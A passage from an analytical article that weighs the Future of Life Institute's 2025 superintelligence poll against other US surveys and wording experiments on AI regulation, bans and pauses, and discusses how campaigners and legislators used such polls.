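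The survey offers at least as much support for pharmaceutical-style regulation, the policy Tegmark defended in the debate, as for the position behind the headline 64%. Support for such regulation was higher and concerns an actual approach to regulation, though it is more vulnerable to respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Ball's last objection would apply however well FLI had measured opinion. He said the founders of the United States were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse" and built institutions to slow it down.

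### Use by campaigners and legislators in 2026

FLI's website still carried the press release in 2026, including the 95% claim. The page is now dated March 2026 and its text refers to a "new poll", so a reader could easily think the survey was conducted that spring.

There is little evidence that legislators used the survey. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders' office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. But BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reported that when Sanders argued for AI regulation earlier that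 year, he cited Gallup and Semafor surveys. Within a week of the announcement, the bill's supporters also had a poll on the bill itself, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

FLI's 64% is a poor match for the bill's permanent ban, since only the 30% who answered "never" clearly wanted one. The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the survey did. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is closer to the survey's Expert-level AI, which only 17% of respondents wanted to rule out forever. The bill's temporary pause is a better match for the survey, in which 64% supported an "immediate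 pause" on advanced AI.

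## Whether other polls and wording experiments agree

Other polls support the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) main point that most Americans want caution with advanced AI. Support for a ban is much less clear because it changes with the alternative the pollster offers.

### The claim to be first

At least two surveys in 2023 had covered American attitudes to the development of "AGI" and "superintelligence", though the Future of Life Institute wrote that, to its knowledge, its 2025 survey was the first large public one specifically on the subject. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

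YouGov ran one such poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to advocate oversight of AI. It questioned 1,118 voters online between 2 and 6 September 2023, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models* (2023). 80.lv's *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI* reports that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% were unsure. FLI's figures two years later were almost the same, with 64% not bought in, 16% bought in, and 20% ambiguous or unsure. Unlike FLI's headline question, the 2023 question was about regulation, so in that respect it is better evidence of support for a prohibition.

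The Sentience Institute's nationally representative 2023 survey found 63% support for banning AGI that is smarter than humans, and 64% for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. It gave respondents no definitions, which weakens the suspicion that the long description of superhuman AI in FLI's survey created the majority there.

But the same respondents were more likely to support bans on sentient AI (70%), AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%) than a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The Sentience Institute suggested that support for the bans on enhanced humans and hybrids might reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky. The same could be true of support for a ban on superintelligence.

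FLI could still say that its survey was larger than the AI Policy Institute's and devoted to the subject. It had reason to know of the institute's polling because, in July 2024, FLI's website promoted an institute poll on a California AI bill.

### Polls on AI in general

FLI sponsored the survey, and at least part of the sample came from an online panel. Both are reasons to doubt the results. Polls by news organisations and universities help address these doubts, although their questions are mostly about AI in general.

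In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question usefully included competition with China, which is probably the most common argument against slowing down. Gallup likewise found that 80% wanted safety rules even if development slowed as a result.

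In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That this matches FLI's figure is another coincidence. NORC normally recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so the result shouldn't depend on volunteers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents in a nationally representative 2026 survey of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

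These results make it unlikely that FLI's sponsorship or sampling produced the general caution in its survey. They can't confirm the 64%, because a person may think AI is moving too fast without having a view on superintelligence. One of the results, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), concluded from its poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. FLI's result is compatible with this, since FLI asked about a more extreme technology and 34% of its respondents would accept superhuman AI after confirmation that it was safe.

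### A ban or safety standards

The AI Policy Institute tested support for a ban more directly in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey used volunteer online panels and had a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. One question offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on building any AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved that the new systems would be safe. Another offered a choice between the same ban and "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to take safety and security measures, including preventing their most advanced models from evading human control.

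| Question | For prevention, delay or a ban | For the alternative | In between or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023: regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| FLI, 2025: not bought in or bought in | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026: temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026: temporary ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

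The first three results are nearly identical. When voters could choose binding safety rules instead, support for the ban fell by two-thirds. The AI Policy Institute concluded that the 63% looked like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

It found a similar pattern for data centres. Given a choice between banning new ones locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails.

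This is the most serious challenge to reading FLI's 64% as support for a prohibition. FLI's question offered middle answers, which 16% chose, so it was less stark than a choice between a ban and no rules. But the survey doesn't show how many of the 64% would have been content with strict safety standards.

The comparison is limited because the 2026 ban would have covered every AI system more powerful than today's, including an ordinary improvement to a chatbot, so it is easier to oppose than a ban on superintelligence. The guardrails option also promised human control. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions included the counterargument, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) mentions no drawback to either guardrails or the ban. The institute advocates guardrails, so it benefits from a finding that voters prefer them to both extremes. A fairer test would ask voters to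 choose between guardrails, with their drawbacks stated, and a ban on superintelligence alone.

The same survey included a statement close to FLI's position, that AI companies should hold off building smarter-than-human systems until they can show they can control them. Voters agreed by 82% to 8%. The format probably explains much of the difference from FLI's 64%. People could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, which encourages them to agree regardless of the statement. They had also just read a statement that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. FLI's question, which offered several answers, seems a more demanding test.

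At least 48% of the voters must have both agreed with that statement and preferred guardrails to the ban (82 + 66 − 100). They may see safety standards as the way companies would demonstrate control, which would make the two answers consistent. Many of the people who gave FLI's conditional answer may see safety standards the same way.

In a September 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, 68% backed the Sanders and Casar bill, Common Dreams reported. This result seems to show the opposite, but it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban, because the bill combines the ban with a temporary pause, and a voter who mainly wants regulation could support it for the pause alone. The pollster's description must also have mattered a great deal, since few respondents can have known much about a bill announced only days earlier.

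### Why 58% is not a fall from 64%

In September 2026 Bryson Gillette, the firm that had conducted FLI's survey, asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposition was 6 points lower than in FLI's survey a year earlier, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had fallen.

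Chance is probably not the explanation. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 1000) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.

Even if weighting increased that margin by half, to about 5.6 points, it would still be just under the gap. But the two surveys measured different things, so the margin of error doesn't help in comparing them.

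FLI's survey covered all adults and the later one covered only registered voters, but this difference can't explain the gap by itself. If about 70% of adults are registered and 58% of those were already cautious when FLI asked, 78% of unregistered adults would have needed to be cautious to bring the total to 64% (0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 78 = 64). That is unlikely, because unregistered adults are younger on average, and younger people in FLI's survey were less cautious.

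The difference between the questions matters more. FLI asked how superhuman AI should be developed, and one answer allowed development after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The 2026 figure is for people who oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Someone who wants confirmation first might say they oppose this, since nobody has provided the confirmation, or might say they support it with conditions. The word "companies" could also matter, because some people would trust a government or international project more.

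The two figures are therefore consistent with no change in opinion. The 30% who told FLI "never" would presumably all oppose companies building it. Another 34% wanted confirmation first. If most of them, making up 28% of the sample, would also have called themselves opposed, and nobody else would have, then opposition was already 58% in 2025. But if only half of the 34% would have, opposition was about 47% in 2025, and 58% would be a rise of 11 points.

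Respondents also read different descriptions of superintelligence. The 2026 definition was AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. FLI's description was much longer and mentioned both sides of the controversy.

Small differences between questions can look like a trend. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so, which means the overall figure must have been below 71%. Wording or chance is a more likely cause than a change in public opinion within three weeks. To find out whether opinion on superhuman AI has changed, Bryson Gillette would need to ask a new sample of adults its 2025 question, with the same description.

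### Experiments on wording

Nobody appears to have published a critique of the FLI survey's method, but its design raises some doubts that experiments on similar questions can help assess.

The Sentience Institute's survey included a small test of acquiescence on AI policy. 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked whether they supported it, and 37% opposed it when asked whether they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, even without counting anyone neutral or unsure, so they can't both be accurate. At most 63% can have supported regulation in the second version, 8 points fewer than in the first. If acquiescence shifted the answers to both versions equally, it added at least 4 points to the 71%. This supports the suspicion that acquiescence raised the figures for FLI's list of policies, such as the 64% for an immediate pause, but the effect is too small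 to remove the majority.

Respondents may also have heard too little of the opposing case. After FLI's open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in three different wordings and found 58%, 61% and 60% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed people messages for and against a pause before asking, and 51% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to a list of polls by the research group AI Impacts. Support was 7 to 10 points lower in this more balanced version, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

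FLI's description already mentioned proponents and critics, so its 64% probably needs a smaller correction. Subtracting the full 7 to 10 points would leave 54–57%. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey also suggests that counterarguments have a limited effect on support. It included opponents' argument that mandatory safety tests before release would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Even so, 71% of voters supported the tests and 13% opposed them, close to FLI's 73% and 12% for slow, heavily regulated development.

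Mentioning legal enforcement may also lower support. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, included in the AI Impacts list, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. Support was higher in most of the 2023 polls that asked about a pause without mentioning enforcement. The polls differ in other ways, but this fits the objection that people can want companies to hold back without wanting a law to make them.

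The treatment of undecided people can have a larger effect than any of these. AI Impacts lists two YouGov results for a six-month pause:

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll | 30% | 26% | 13% | 7% | 76% |
| Second poll | 58% | 22% | 11% | 8% | 99% |

Support was 56% in one poll and 80% in the other. In the first, 24% of respondents were undecided, compared with almost nobody in the second, presumably because the second poll didn't offer "not sure" as an answer or excluded people who chose it. Among people who took a side, support was 74% and 81%, so most of the gap disappears. Comparisons of FLI's 64% with other polls should also account for the undecided share, because only about 4% of FLI's respondents were unsure.

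The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of advanced models, to 78%, for mandatory standards rather than no regulation. Oversight had a clear lead every time, which weakens the objection that a pollster can get any answer by choosing the right words. But support varied by 19 points, so the percentage from any one wording, including FLI's, is only a rough measure.

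The institute says it used split samples, in which random groups see different versions, for several topics. Its toplines mark no split for the questions about bans and guardrails, so the same people probably answered all of them in turn. In that case, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails a moment later. Seeing the options side by side may have encouraged some of them to choose guardrails as the middle option.

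### How much people care

People can take a side in a poll even if the issue matters little to them. FLI's survey came closest to measuring whether the issue mattered to people by asking how often they had thought about AI's long-term effects on society. About half said they had done so with some frequency. Bryson Gillette reported no question that ranked AI against other issues such as prices or health care.

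The Argument (2026), a magazine that runs its own polls, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and asked them to name their two top issues. While 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as a top issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general.

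Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may also have called extinction "likely" without much thought. Either would help explain the large swings in support for a ban, since people who rarely think about a question have less reason to give the same answer when the options change.

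This could change. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. But people may not be good at predicting that, and the question was not about whether AI would become more important to them.
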